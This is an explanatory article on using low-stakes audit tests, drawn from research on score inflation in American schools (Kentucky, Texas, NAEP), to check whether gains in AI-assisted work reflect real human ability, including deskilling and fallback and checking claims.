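# Using low-stakes audit tests to detect inflated capability in human-AI teams

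## Score inflation, audit tests and AI-assisted work

An audit test is an independent, low-stakes test that researchers use to check whether gains on a more important test are real. The idea comes from American education, where states judge schools by their pupils' exam scores. When scores rise, an audit test helps show whether pupils know more or have only become better at the exam. Work with artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question. If a team's output improves after it starts using an AI system, the improvement does not show whether the people on the team have become more able, and some of them may have become less able.

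### Score inflation

The usual illustration is a vocabulary test. In *Measuring Up*, an article for American teachers, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine that wants to hire student interns with large vocabularies. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), who retells the example in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*. The magazine can't test every word, so it picks 40, leaving out words so rare that no applicant knows them or so common that every applicant does. This works reasonably well because an applicant who knows more of the 40 probably knows more of the 11,000.

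Now suppose that someone who has seen the test gives every applicant a short lesson on the 40 words just before they take it. Most applicants score high, and an applicant who listened closely can beat one who didn't but knows thousands more words. The test had no flaw, and the applicants really do know those 40 words, but their scores are no longer a guide to the rest of their vocabulary.

This is score inflation, a gain on a measure that is larger than the gain in the ability people take the measure to show. The target measure is the one people are judged by and try to raise. Here it is the 40-word test, and in American schools it is usually the state exam.

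Teachers rarely hand out the questions in advance, but they can get some of the same effect in ways that look legitimate. They can spend more time on topics the exam usually covers and less on those it usually leaves out. Pupils then do know the favoured topics, as the interns knew their 40 words, and the score is misleading only as a measure of the whole subject. Teachers can also coach pupils in tricks that make the score overstate even their knowledge of the tested topic. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, cite a preparation book for the Massachusetts exam. Its author had noticed that questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers, and advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who follows that advice can get the marks without being able to use the theorem.

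When little depends on a test, a small sample of questions can represent the whole subject, since pupils who are good at one part tend to be good at the others. Pressure to raise the score weakens that link, and gains on the tested parts no longer predict gains elsewhere. Koretz and Béguin treat this as a case of Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Researchers have found such distortions in many fields besides education, and score inflation in schools can be very large. But Koretz and Béguin point out that a system that judges people by results can do a lot of good on balance even with some distortion, so the law is not a reason to stop measuring.

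Some preparation raises scores without inflating them. If teachers find a better method or teach more, pupils learn more, and Koretz expects those gains to appear on other tests and outside school. An audit test relies on this difference between real gains, which should carry over, and inflated ones.

### What makes a test an audit test

An audit test has to measure much the same ability as the target measure, or a difference between the two would not be evidence of inflation. Its questions must be independent of the target measure's, so that preparing for the target measure does not also prepare people for the audit. The stakes should be low, because if people have strong reasons to raise their audit scores, those scores will eventually become inflated too. In the United States, researchers have most often used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given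 to samples of pupils. According to Koretz and Béguin, they use it because it is broad, it reflects some consensus about what schools should teach, and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it.

Researchers compare gains on the two tests rather than score levels. Suppose a state's pupils get 70 percent of the marks on the state exam and 55 percent on the audit test. The gap could reflect inflation, but it could equally mean that the audit is harder or that pupils try less when nothing depends on the result. If those differences stay about the same from year to year, they cancel out when researchers compare gains. Because the two tests usually have different scales, researchers express each gain in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If scores rise over four years by 0.40 SD on the state exam and 0.10 SD on the audit, 0.30 SD of the exam gain does not appear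 on the audit.

That 0.30 may have causes other than inflation. Pupils' effort on the audit may have fallen over the four years, or the mix of pupils who took it may have changed. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, also note that two tests built to support different conclusions will show somewhat different gains even when pupils have really improved. Better administration would not fix this problem. Koretz and Hamilton consider the simple comparison of trends useful only when the gap is very large.

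### From state exams to AI-assisted output

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a workplace example. An organization uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff review each code change, but an automated checker does much of the detailed work, so reviewing gets faster. If the checker fails, the organization's policy is that experienced staff will review the changes themselves.

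That policy depends on a capability claim, a statement about ability that someone uses a score to support. Here the claim is that the staff can still find the errors on their own. The number the organization sees every week, errors caught with the checker running, measures assisted performance, which is how well people do a task with the AI they normally use. It is also the target measure. An audit would give the same reviewers comparable changes without the checker and with no consequences attached to the results, then repeat this some months later to measure their unassisted performance and its trend. The audit would also need an access regime, a rule about which tools and sources people may use, because results from a reviewer with a search engine aren't comparable to results from one who has only the code.

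Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this situation, and their numerical illustration shows how much the two measures could differ. With the least informative checker in the model, the organization catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the most informative checker, it catches 99.3 percent, but it then has so little reason to pay for practice that it keeps none, and its staff catch only 21.5 percent at the first failure. These numbers come from assumptions, not from a real company. In the model, the weekly figure improves while the ability behind the policy declines. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or foolish, and the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

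The analogy with schools has a major flaw, however. Test preparation changes what a score represents, but the pupil still answers every question, whereas AI does part of the work. Performance will usually drop without AI, just as a carpenter slows down without a power saw, and this drop is not evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a way to test people who check online claims with AI. It calls the difference between performance with and without the tool at one moment the tool-removal cost. Trattner stresses that this measures what the tool adds now, not lost skill or psychological dependence. The made-up figures below, for four reviewers who each look for 100 planted errors, show why the distinction matters.

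| Reviewer | Alone, before AI | With AI, a year later | Alone, a year later | Tool-removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Ben | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Carla | 60 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Dev, a new hire | 20 | 90 | 25 | 65 |

All four look the same with AI. Ben finds 30 fewer errors without it, even though his unassisted performance has not declined. Carla finds 45 fewer, and hers has declined, but you can see this only in the first column. If she had started at 45, her other three figures would be the same and there would be no loss to report. An organization that switches the AI off for one afternoon and sees a drop therefore learns what the AI contributes but very little about its people. To learn about them, it needs unassisted results from at least two dates, or a comparison with similar people who worked differently.

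A second, less troubling difference is that gains from AI assistance can be valuable even if people can't reproduce them alone. Koretz regards gains that are specific to one test as worthless, which is reasonable for a test. But if a company's reviewers catch 90 errors with AI where they used to catch 60, its software has fewer errors. The gain becomes inflated only when someone uses it to support a claim about what the reviewers could do alone, and for many tasks nobody needs to make that claim.

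### Performance, learning and two ways to lack a skill

Psychologists had a reason to distrust assisted results long before generative AI, because performance during practice is a poor guide to learning, meaning what people retain afterwards. Trattner takes this distinction from a 2015 review by the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, as does *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026). Conditions that make practice go smoothly can reduce what people retain, and the reverse also happens. For example, recalling material from memory can feel harder than other ways of studying but produce better results later.

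AI can make practice go very smoothly, but smooth practice doesn't show how the AI affects learning. An assistant that explains and gives hints may teach a good deal, while one that hands over finished answers may remove the effort through which people learn. Riva and colleagues conclude that the same technology can support learning or displace it, depending on its design and how people use it. Gan and Gan point out that a single result taken while the assistance is present cannot show whether a person is learning.

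Trattner therefore sets conditions for testing the lasting effects of earlier AI use. People must work without the AI or anything equivalent to it. The tasks must be new, because otherwise the test might only show that people remember old answers. Some time must pass before the test, so that a short-lived effect is not mistaken for a lasting one. The result must also be compared with a named alternative, because people who practised with AI may do better than people who did not practise but worse than people who practised alone. In what follows, "transfer effect" means the effect of earlier AI-assisted practice on later unassisted performance, relative to a named alternative.

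Low unassisted performance can result from deskilling or never-skilling. *AI as Teammate (2026)*, a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the loss of a skill a person once had, because AI now does the work that used to exercise it. Each decision to delegate may be sensible when a person makes it, but the decisions add up to a loss of skill. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill at all. Riva and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2026 article on medical education, and it matters most for people at the start of their careers. Junior staff have traditionally learned judgment by writing first drafts and sorting through data, as Dunham (2026) observes in *ServiceNow’s ‘mind gym’ gives employees a workout in critical thinking*, and AI can now do much of that work.

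Detecting deskilling and never-skilling requires different comparisons. Deskilling appears as a fall from a person's own earlier result, as with Carla, provided that somebody recorded that result. Never-skilling involves no fall, so the person has to be compared with earlier new hires. Dev's small improvement, from 20 to 25, is no cause for concern if new hires used to reach 25 in their first year without AI, but if they used to reach 50, something has gone wrong with Dev's training.

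### Whether anyone runs such an audit

Applying audit tests to AI-assisted work is an adaptation rather than an established practice. A brief search found no organization that both gives repeated low-stakes tests of unassisted ability and compares the trend in those scores with the trend in assisted output. Some may do so without publishing anything.

Researchers have proposed several parts of such an audit test. Riva and colleagues recommend that organizations measure how well people work without AI alongside what they produce with it, and use the results to monitor the organization, not to screen individuals. They say this idea still needs validation. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a paper on how firms should invest in workers' skills, suggests having people do some tasks without AI and measuring their skills repeatedly to estimate how fast they erode or grow.

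Companies' current efforts to counter deskilling mostly consist of practice without AI. For *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) surveyed 70 senior executives for the Boston Consulting Group. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organizations, though this was an impression, not a measurement. Only one company in ten had an organization-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it. Examples include an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month and an American telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI. Dunham describes how the software company ServiceNow builds moments without AI into its training. These practices may well help people keep their skills, but none, as described, tracks those skills over time in a way that could be compared with the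 gain in output.

Formal tests also exist, but they serve other purposes. The Straits Institute for Applied AI has developed a test in which candidates produce work with an AI assistant, then answer questions about that work with the assistant switched off. The aim is to measure skill in using AI (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that worries about critical thinking would push half of all organizations to require "AI-free" skills assessments through 2026. Its prediction concerned hiring, where candidates have good reason to prepare for the test.

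Gan and Gan collect closer precedents from older kinds of automation. To stay on active status, a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and every licensee takes an annual operating test. This measurement is regular and serious, but a test that people must pass to keep working is not low-stakes, and it checks whether they meet a standard and does not compare gains. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, out of concern that constant automation does not reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and was not well equipped to determine how often they flew by hand.

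## What audit tests found in schools

The best evidence on how audit tests perform comes from American schools, where researchers have compared scores on official and independent tests for more than thirty years. They have repeatedly found that scores rose much more on the official test, but have had a harder time establishing why.

### A district with two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in an unnamed large, high-poverty urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar product, Test B, and published each school's median score. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for Test C for four years, so the former target test could now serve as an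 audit.

The district reported results as grade equivalents, in which each 0.1 is a month of school. A score of 3.7 is average for a pupil seven months into third grade, about when the district held its tests. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C. In the first year of Test B it scored 3.7, partly because the new test had more recent and harder national norms. By 1990 it was back to 4.3. On Test C, however, the median school scored 3.83 in 1990, about four months below its 1986 result on the identical test, even though the published scores suggested that schools had recovered from the change of test. When the researchers applied newer norms to Test C, the figure fell to 3.7, six months lower than on Test B. The gap varied between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

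In reading, scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, much as in mathematics. But scores on Test B had hardly risen since the district introduced it, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. The 1986 reading scores may therefore have been inflated, but there was little sign of new inflation on Test B.

The researchers also checked whether pupils had made little effort because the test didn't count. They gave some pupils another version of Test B, with the same format but different questions and nothing at stake. Scores came within one month, or two percentile points, of those on the official test. Pupils had taken the official Test B a few weeks earlier, so practice may have masked some of the effect of lower effort, but probably not a six-month drop in scores.

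Finally, the researchers wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because open-ended questions are harder for everyone, the researchers used results from two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored seven months lower on the new test in mathematics and three months lower in reading. All these results came from one grade in one district, and the researchers called them preliminary. Still, different groups of pupils took the new test and Test C, and both groups did much worse in mathematics than they had on Test B.

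### State exams and the national assessment

Most later researchers used NAEP as their audit. Each pupil answers only some of its questions, so the whole test can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could answer. Trained administrators, rather than classroom teachers, give the test. It also produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher has little to gain by preparing a class for it. But it provides few data points. At state level it covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, usually every two years.

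Kentucky had the most extreme gap. Its exam, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), looked hard to coach for because it consisted of essays, practical tasks and collected classwork, with no multiple-choice questions (Education Week, 1995). Its designers had partly followed NAEP's framework. Yet between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about 0.75 SD on KIRIS and not at all on NAEP, according to a 1995 review by Ronald Hambleton and others, cited in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). A real gain of that size would have placed the average 1994 pupil above about three-quarters of 1992 pupils. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that NAEP had shown the state's gains to be "bogus".

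In 1998 Koretz and Sheila Barron extended the comparison. Kentucky's mathematics scores in grades 4 and 8 rose only about a quarter as much on NAEP as on KIRIS, and the NAEP gains were no larger than was typical of other states. High-school pupils' large KIRIS gains in reading and mathematics did not appear on the ACT, a college-admissions test. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, because applicants have good reason to try hard on the ACT. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the exam than to better knowledge or skills.

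Kentucky's experience also showed that tying a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation. Koretz argued in another Education Week piece (2008) that scores on such a test can still inflate if teachers can predict what it will contain and neglect the rest. Koretz and Béguin add that examiners can ask about each standard in many ways, so a test with a question on every standard still leaves most of the subject untested.

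The most celebrated gains were in Texas, where scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared the gains on TAAS with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 SD on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, up to 0.49 SD, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 SD on NAEP. NAEP reading scores also rose in the rest of the country, so even these smaller gains were mostly not unique to Texas.

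In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, depending on the group, which was well above the national gain. The TAAS gains over a slightly later period were larger still, so the audit supported part of the claimed gain, which was apparently real, while casting doubt on the rest.

Chicago allowed a similar comparison within a city. It was the first large urban district to introduce a comprehensive accountability system, according to *High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob's summary of his research there for Education Next. Scores on the district's own test rose sharply, but Jacob found that younger pupils made no matching gain on a state exam with less at stake. His later study of several states, *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), found considerable inflation even though the states' testing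 systems were quite different.

In New York, the average score on the eighth-grade mathematics exam rose nearly seven times as much in the exam's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over a four-year period that included them. Koretz and colleagues recount that this led the state's education commissioner and the head of its board of regents to take the unusual step of saying publicly that the scores were misleading. The two officials also promised to make the exams less predictable and supported research on score inflation, including the first trials of audit items inside the exam.

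Koretz and colleagues also report that several studies found gains on state tests two to six times those on NAEP. Such ratios can mislead because they depend heavily on the size of the audit gain, so the difference in SD is a safer figure. If the state gain is 0.12 SD, an audit gain of 0.06 SD gives a ratio of two and an audit gain of 0.02 SD gives a ratio of six, though the gap between the state and audit gains is only 0.04 SD larger in the second case. In Kentucky reading there was no audit gain, so the ratio is undefined.

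The famous cases are far from typical by that measure. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state and NAEP results from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic and any state test that had changed in the meantime. State scores rose more than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 SD every two years, a fifteenth of the Kentucky reading gap. Two earlier studies, one of four states in the 1990s and the other of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, had found about 0.08 SD. Even a gap of 0.05 SD matters when real progress is slow. From 2015, state scores rose by 0.04 SD in a typical two-year period while NAEP scores fell by 0.01 SD, so pupils appeared to be improving on the state tests but not on NAEP. The gap also varied over time, and was close to zero between 2011 and 2013.

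NAEP sometimes needs checking too. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test rose from 3.9 to 8.9 percent. Excluding more pupils with disabilities or limited English could have raised the average without anyone reading better. Federal officials hired Lauress Wise to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done, using their scores on the state exam. Education Week (1999) reported that Wise concluded the gain held up, though the study was criticized as too optimistic. An organization would face the same problem if it excused its weakest staff from an audit, or if they were more often on leave during it.

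### Which pupils' scores were most inflated

In Texas, the reading gap between black and white fourth-graders widened slightly on NAEP between 1994 and 1998 but shrank on the state exam, TAAS. By 1998 the gap was about one SD on NAEP and about half that on TAAS, where it had also started out smaller. The gap between Hispanic and white pupils followed the same pattern. Texas officials took credit for closing these gaps, although NAEP scores showed no such improvement.

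Some of the narrowing may have come from the exam's design. Klein and colleagues point out that TAAS was too easy for some pupils, and a pupil who already gets nearly everything right can't improve much. This would hold down the scores of the strongest pupils, who were more often white, and make the gap look smaller. It would also understate the overall TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than the NAEP gains.

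Klein and colleagues gave their own tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. On an open-ended mathematics test, schools with more poor pupils had much lower average scores, as is usual (a correlation of −0.72). On the TAAS mathematics exam, which the same pupils had taken a few weeks earlier, the relationship almost disappeared (0.13). One possible reason is that schools with many poor pupils spent more time on test preparation. But the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

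Later research fits this explanation. Koretz and colleagues cite several studies in which low-income, black and Hispanic pupils caught up on state tests but not on audit tests. Other studies found that teachers in schools with many of these pupils were more likely to drill them on test-style questions. In New York, black and Hispanic pupils narrowed the gap in mathematics mainly by improving on questions about standards that predictably appeared on the exam.

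When states judge schools by the share of pupils who reach a set standard, a school gains most by helping pupils just below it. Under these systems, such pupils seem to progress faster on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. This is some of the better evidence that incentives matter, because the extra gains occur among the pupils whose progress benefits schools most.

In the 1991 district study, by contrast, schools with more minority pupils or more pupils on free lunches did not have larger score drops on Test C. This is weak evidence against the other findings, though, because three-quarters of the schools were at least 70 percent minority, which left few schools to compare them with.

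### Lax security as a rival explanation

Richard Phelps, a testing specialist and persistent critic of Koretz, agrees that score inflation is real and common but blames lax test security rather than high stakes. He starts with the reports that first drew public attention to the problem. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, was surprised that the state's pupils kept scoring above the national average while doing badly on other measures. He looked at other states and found that elementary pupils were above average in all of them. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town in a radio comedy where all the children are above average. In his second report, in 1989, Cannell accused educators of cheating.

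Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that people wrongly blame high stakes for the inflated scores in these reports. With one exception, in Texas, the tests that Cannell studied had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought them from publishers and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, give pupils extra time, reuse the same questions every year and even score the tests. Administrators could then present the results as proof of their own success.

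In a later review, *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, Phelps adds that every high-stakes test Koretz found to be inflated also had lax security. NAEP, by contrast, has outside administrators and tight security. This objection is serious because if state exams differ from NAEP in both stakes and security, a gap between their scores does not show which difference is responsible.

Phelps tried to separate the two with Cannell's data. For each state with enough information, he started with pupils' lead over the national midpoint on the commercial tests, in percentile points, and subtracted the state's advantage on NAEP. The difference is a rough measure of inflation.

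| Group of states | Number of states | Average inflation (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Some high-stakes testing | 13 | 11.4 |
| No high-stakes testing | 12 | 8.2 |
| Lax security | 12 | 10.6 |
| Moderate security | 5 | 9.7 |
| Tight security | 6 | 8.9 |

Cannell's data cannot settle the argument. Inflation was 1.7 points lower in states with tight security than in states with lax security, as Phelps expected. But it was 3.2 points higher in states with high-stakes testing than in states without it, as Koretz would predict, even though the high-stakes states tended to have tighter security. Phelps notes that the difference by stakes is not statistically significant, but the difference by security is no better as evidence, since it is smaller and comes from even fewer states. The table also shows only whether a state had any high-stakes test, not whether the inflated test was one.

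The later studies are more informative. In the 1991 district, scores barely changed on the other version of Test B, which had different questions. This suggests that teachers had not taught pupils the exact questions on Test B. Texas wrote new questions for TAAS every year, so reusing old ones could not have produced the gains there. But the new questions closely resembled the old ones, which the state published, so legitimate practice was very effective. In New York, the uneven improvement also suggests preparation, because someone altering answer sheets would have little reason to favour the standards that the exam tested most predictably.

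Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. In one review of 21 studies, coaching for the SAT, another college-admissions test, raised scores by only 0.09 SD on the verbal section and 0.16 SD in mathematics. Koretz and colleagues reply that SAT coaching differs from test preparation in schools. They also consider the SAT studies weaker, because they must adjust statistically for differences between pupils who chose coaching and pupils who didn't. Most studies of inflation in schools compare the same pupils, or randomly equivalent groups, on two tests.

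Leaked questions therefore explain at most part of the record. Cheating during the exam is harder to rule out. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in the state. A full answer to Phelps would require comparing two tests that differed in stakes but had equally tight security, and no study in this literature did that.

Some of the disagreement is also over the meaning of "high-stakes". Cannell counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers widely reported the scores, whereas Phelps reserves the term for tests with formal consequences. On either definition, Cannell's findings suggest that removing rewards and penalties from a workplace audit may not be enough to prevent inflated scores if the managers who run it can see the tasks in advance and get credit for good results.

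### Why the scores diverge

Klein and colleagues wrote that they "do not know the sources of these differences." They thought narrow preparation for TAAS was a plausible cause but had not tested that explanation. Similarly, reardon and colleagues describe the average gap between state tests and NAEP without treating it as an estimate of inflation. Teaching to the test, cheating, or changes in which pupils take the test could produce the gap. But states may also have taught the material on their own exams well, so that pupils really improved more on it than on what NAEP covers.

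Jacob tried to test this last possibility in Texas using results on individual questions rather than total scores. If TAAS scores rose faster only because the exam emphasised different skills or used different kinds of questions, adjusting for those differences should eliminate the excess. Neither NAEP's use of questions that require written answers nor its use of questions that allow calculators and rulers explained the excess. However, differences in skills and format did explain the larger TAAS gains in fourth grade, but not in eighth.

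The extra improvement in fourth grade was in the skills and formats that TAAS emphasised, and it could still be inflation, depending on the capability claim. The part that reflects those skills could be entirely real if Texas claimed only that pupils had improved at the skills on its list, but it was inflated if Texas claimed that they had become better at mathematics or reading in general. Any part that came from familiarity with the format supports neither claim. For eighth grade, Jacob's analysis rules out one explanation but leaves others, including cheating, changes in effort, changes in who took the tests, and coaching on details too fine for the analysis to pick up.

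A large gap between the two trends is therefore good evidence that ability in the whole subject rose less than the target score, provided that similar people took both tests and their effort did not change much. The gap alone does not justify accusing anyone of cheating or bad teaching, because it can have innocent causes. Finding the cause takes further evidence of the kind these researchers collected, such as a second version of the target test, results on individual questions, or teachers' accounts of how they prepared their pupils.

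## Deciding what to test and writing the tasks

Whether the fourth-grade gains in Texas were inflated depended on what the state claimed they showed. The same is true of AI-assisted output, so whoever designs a workplace audit should write down the capability claim being tested before writing any tasks.

A home insurer might introduce an AI system to help its claims handlers, who read customers' reports of water damage and decide whether to pay and how much. The AI reads each case and drafts a decision, which a handler then approves or changes. Managers might make three claims about the result. The output claim is that handlers and AI together decide more cases correctly than the handlers did before. The fallback claim is that the handlers can do the work without the AI. The checking claim is that the handlers catch the AI's errors.

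The same scores can support the output claim but be misleading about the other two. Suppose the handlers used to decide 70 cases in 100 correctly. Now the AI drafts 88 correctly, and the handlers fix 2 of the 12 bad drafts without adding errors to the others, so the company gets 90 right. The output claim is true, because customers receive 20 more correct decisions. But if the handlers still get 70 right on their own, their ability hasn't grown, and 90 is an inflated measure of it. The checking claim is even less justified, because the handlers miss 10 of the 12 errors. If a new version of the AI drafts 94 correctly, the score will rise to 94 even if the handlers stop correcting anything.

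The fallback and checking claims also need separate tests, because a handler who would decide a case correctly alone may still approve a wrong draft. Gan and Gan cite work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that people who use imperfect decision aids miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its bad advice. Experts make the same errors, and training and instructions have not prevented them.

Research on AI-assisted work gives further reasons to keep the claims separate. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that skill at working with AI is a separate trait from skill at solving problems alone, and that both contribute substantially to what people achieve with AI. A good assisted score could therefore come from either. A rise in assisted performance also doesn't show whether unassisted ability has improved or declined. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports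 that randomized studies reliably find that AI improves assisted performance, but that its effects on unassisted ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that people now produce practice histories, portfolios and even assessment results with AI, so ordinary records are less helpful than they used to be.

"Our handlers can cope without the AI" is too vague to test. Gan and Gan advise organizations to specify which errors matter, when people must find them and what information people would still have. The insurer might write: "If the AI is unavailable for up to five days, experienced handlers with the policy wording and the price guide will decide at least 80 percent of ordinary water-damage cases correctly, working at least half as fast as usual."

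The wording of the claim also determines whom to test. If the company would give every case to ten veterans during an outage, it should audit those ten, and the average handler's ability matters much less. Some claims can't be checked by testing individuals. Riva and colleagues treat an organization's ability to pass knowledge between teams, or to keep working after people leave, as separate from its staff's skills.

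### The calculator objection

Many people would say that the fallback claim is irrelevant and that employers should test the person with the tool. Accountants use spreadsheets, and no employer tests them on long division. Some researchers make a similar argument about evaluating AI systems. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes scoring human-AI teams on whether they achieve something that neither the person nor the AI could achieve alone, or achieve it much better than either could. *UpBench* (2025), a paper on testing AI with real jobs, describes a similar proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly.

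The history of calculators gives the objection some support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 1986 review which found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. The SAT began allowing calculators in 1994.

The objection is right about the output claim. An insurer that will never need its handlers to work alone has no fallback claim to audit and needn't pay for the test. But an insurer makes a fallback claim if it plans for handlers to take over during an outage, and a checking claim if it tells customers that a person checks every decision. A score for the person and the tool together can't support either claim. The law can also impose a checking claim. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people, though Gan and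 Gan note that it does not specify how to maintain that competence while AI does the routine work.

School testing has also used more than one unit, measuring pupils both with and without a calculator. NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP, sorts mathematics questions into three groups. Pupils have no use for a calculator on "inactive" questions, may choose to use one on "neutral" questions, and would struggle without one on "active" questions. Under one NAEP framework, pupils had no calculator for about two-thirds of the mathematics test and could use one for the rest.

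A calculator also leaves more of the work to its user, who still has to decide what to compute. An AI system can often complete the whole task, so the person may have contributed almost nothing to a good assisted score.

The objection is more convincing when applied to parts of a job. An insurer loses nothing it needs if a claims handler can no longer add up repair costs by hand. But the handler still has to be able to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak, because many policies cover one and not the other. An audit designer therefore has to consider each part of the job separately.

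### Performance elements and their weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, developed a method for this that Koretz and Béguin later used to design audit items. It breaks both the test and the claimed ability into performance elements. The term is deliberately loose and covers anything in a person's performance that affects the score or matters to the claimed ability. For a claims handler, elements include understanding an exclusion clause and knowing where the case screen shows the date of the damage.

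Each element has two weights. Its effective test weight is the amount by which the score changes when performance on that element changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If the score ζ is some function of performance on the elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective test weight of element i is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ.

The function can take any form. If the score is a weighted average, for instance, λᵢ is the weight on element i. The other weight, the inference weight, is the element's importance to the capability claim. Someone has to judge this importance because no formula gives it, and in practice people usually leave these judgments vague and incomplete.

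Comparing the two weights sorts the elements into three sets. Tested elements matter to the claim and affect the score, though perhaps in the wrong proportions. Implicit elements matter to the claim but do not appear in the test, and this set is very large when the claim is broad. The remaining elements, such as familiarity with a particular question format, affect the score but have an inference weight of zero. A score supports the claim to the extent that performance on the elements in the test, weighted as the test weights them, predicts performance on everything the claim covers.

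A test can pass that check when developers first try it out and fail it later. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence from low-stakes trials is not enough to justify using a test to hold people accountable. Similarly, the insurer's monthly quality score may have tracked handlers' ability well when they did all the work themselves, but that is no reason to trust it now.

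AI can change an element's effective test weight even if nobody alters the scoring. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* contains a simple model that makes this clear. Suppose that a person can do a task unaided with probability F, and otherwise sends in the AI's answer, which passes with probability c. The chance of passing is then

P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F.

The slope of P with respect to F is 1 − c, so the better the AI is at the task, the less the result depends on the person. With c = 0.9, a rise in a handler's own success rate from 30 to 50 percent raises the assisted pass rate only from 93 to 95 percent. A fall from 50 to 30 percent would be just as hard to detect. The model is crude, since real people edit AI answers and sometimes fail tasks they could have done.

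Gan and Gan reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, a more informative checker usually reduces the number of errors that an extra unit of human skill prevents while the checker is working. They acknowledge that some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable. Where the usual pattern holds, the assisted score becomes least sensitive to the skills that the fallback claim is about.

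### Reallocation, coaching and delegation

Koretz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test preparation, apart from cheating, that inflate scores. Reallocation means moving time and effort from elements with low test weights to those with high ones. It inflates the total score only if the neglected elements have substantial inference weights, so dropping a topic that nobody cares about doesn't inflate the score.

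Coaching means concentrating on details of the test that do not matter to the claim. Some coaching exploits the format, as when pupils solve multiple-choice problems by eliminating wrong answers. Other coaching uses genuine content that is too narrow to matter by itself. The Massachusetts preparation book with the Pythagorean ratios also drilled pupils in the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the exam often tested it. A pupil who knows only this rule can appear to understand triangles in general. Coaching therefore distorts the result for each element as well as the total, whereas reallocation distorts only the total.

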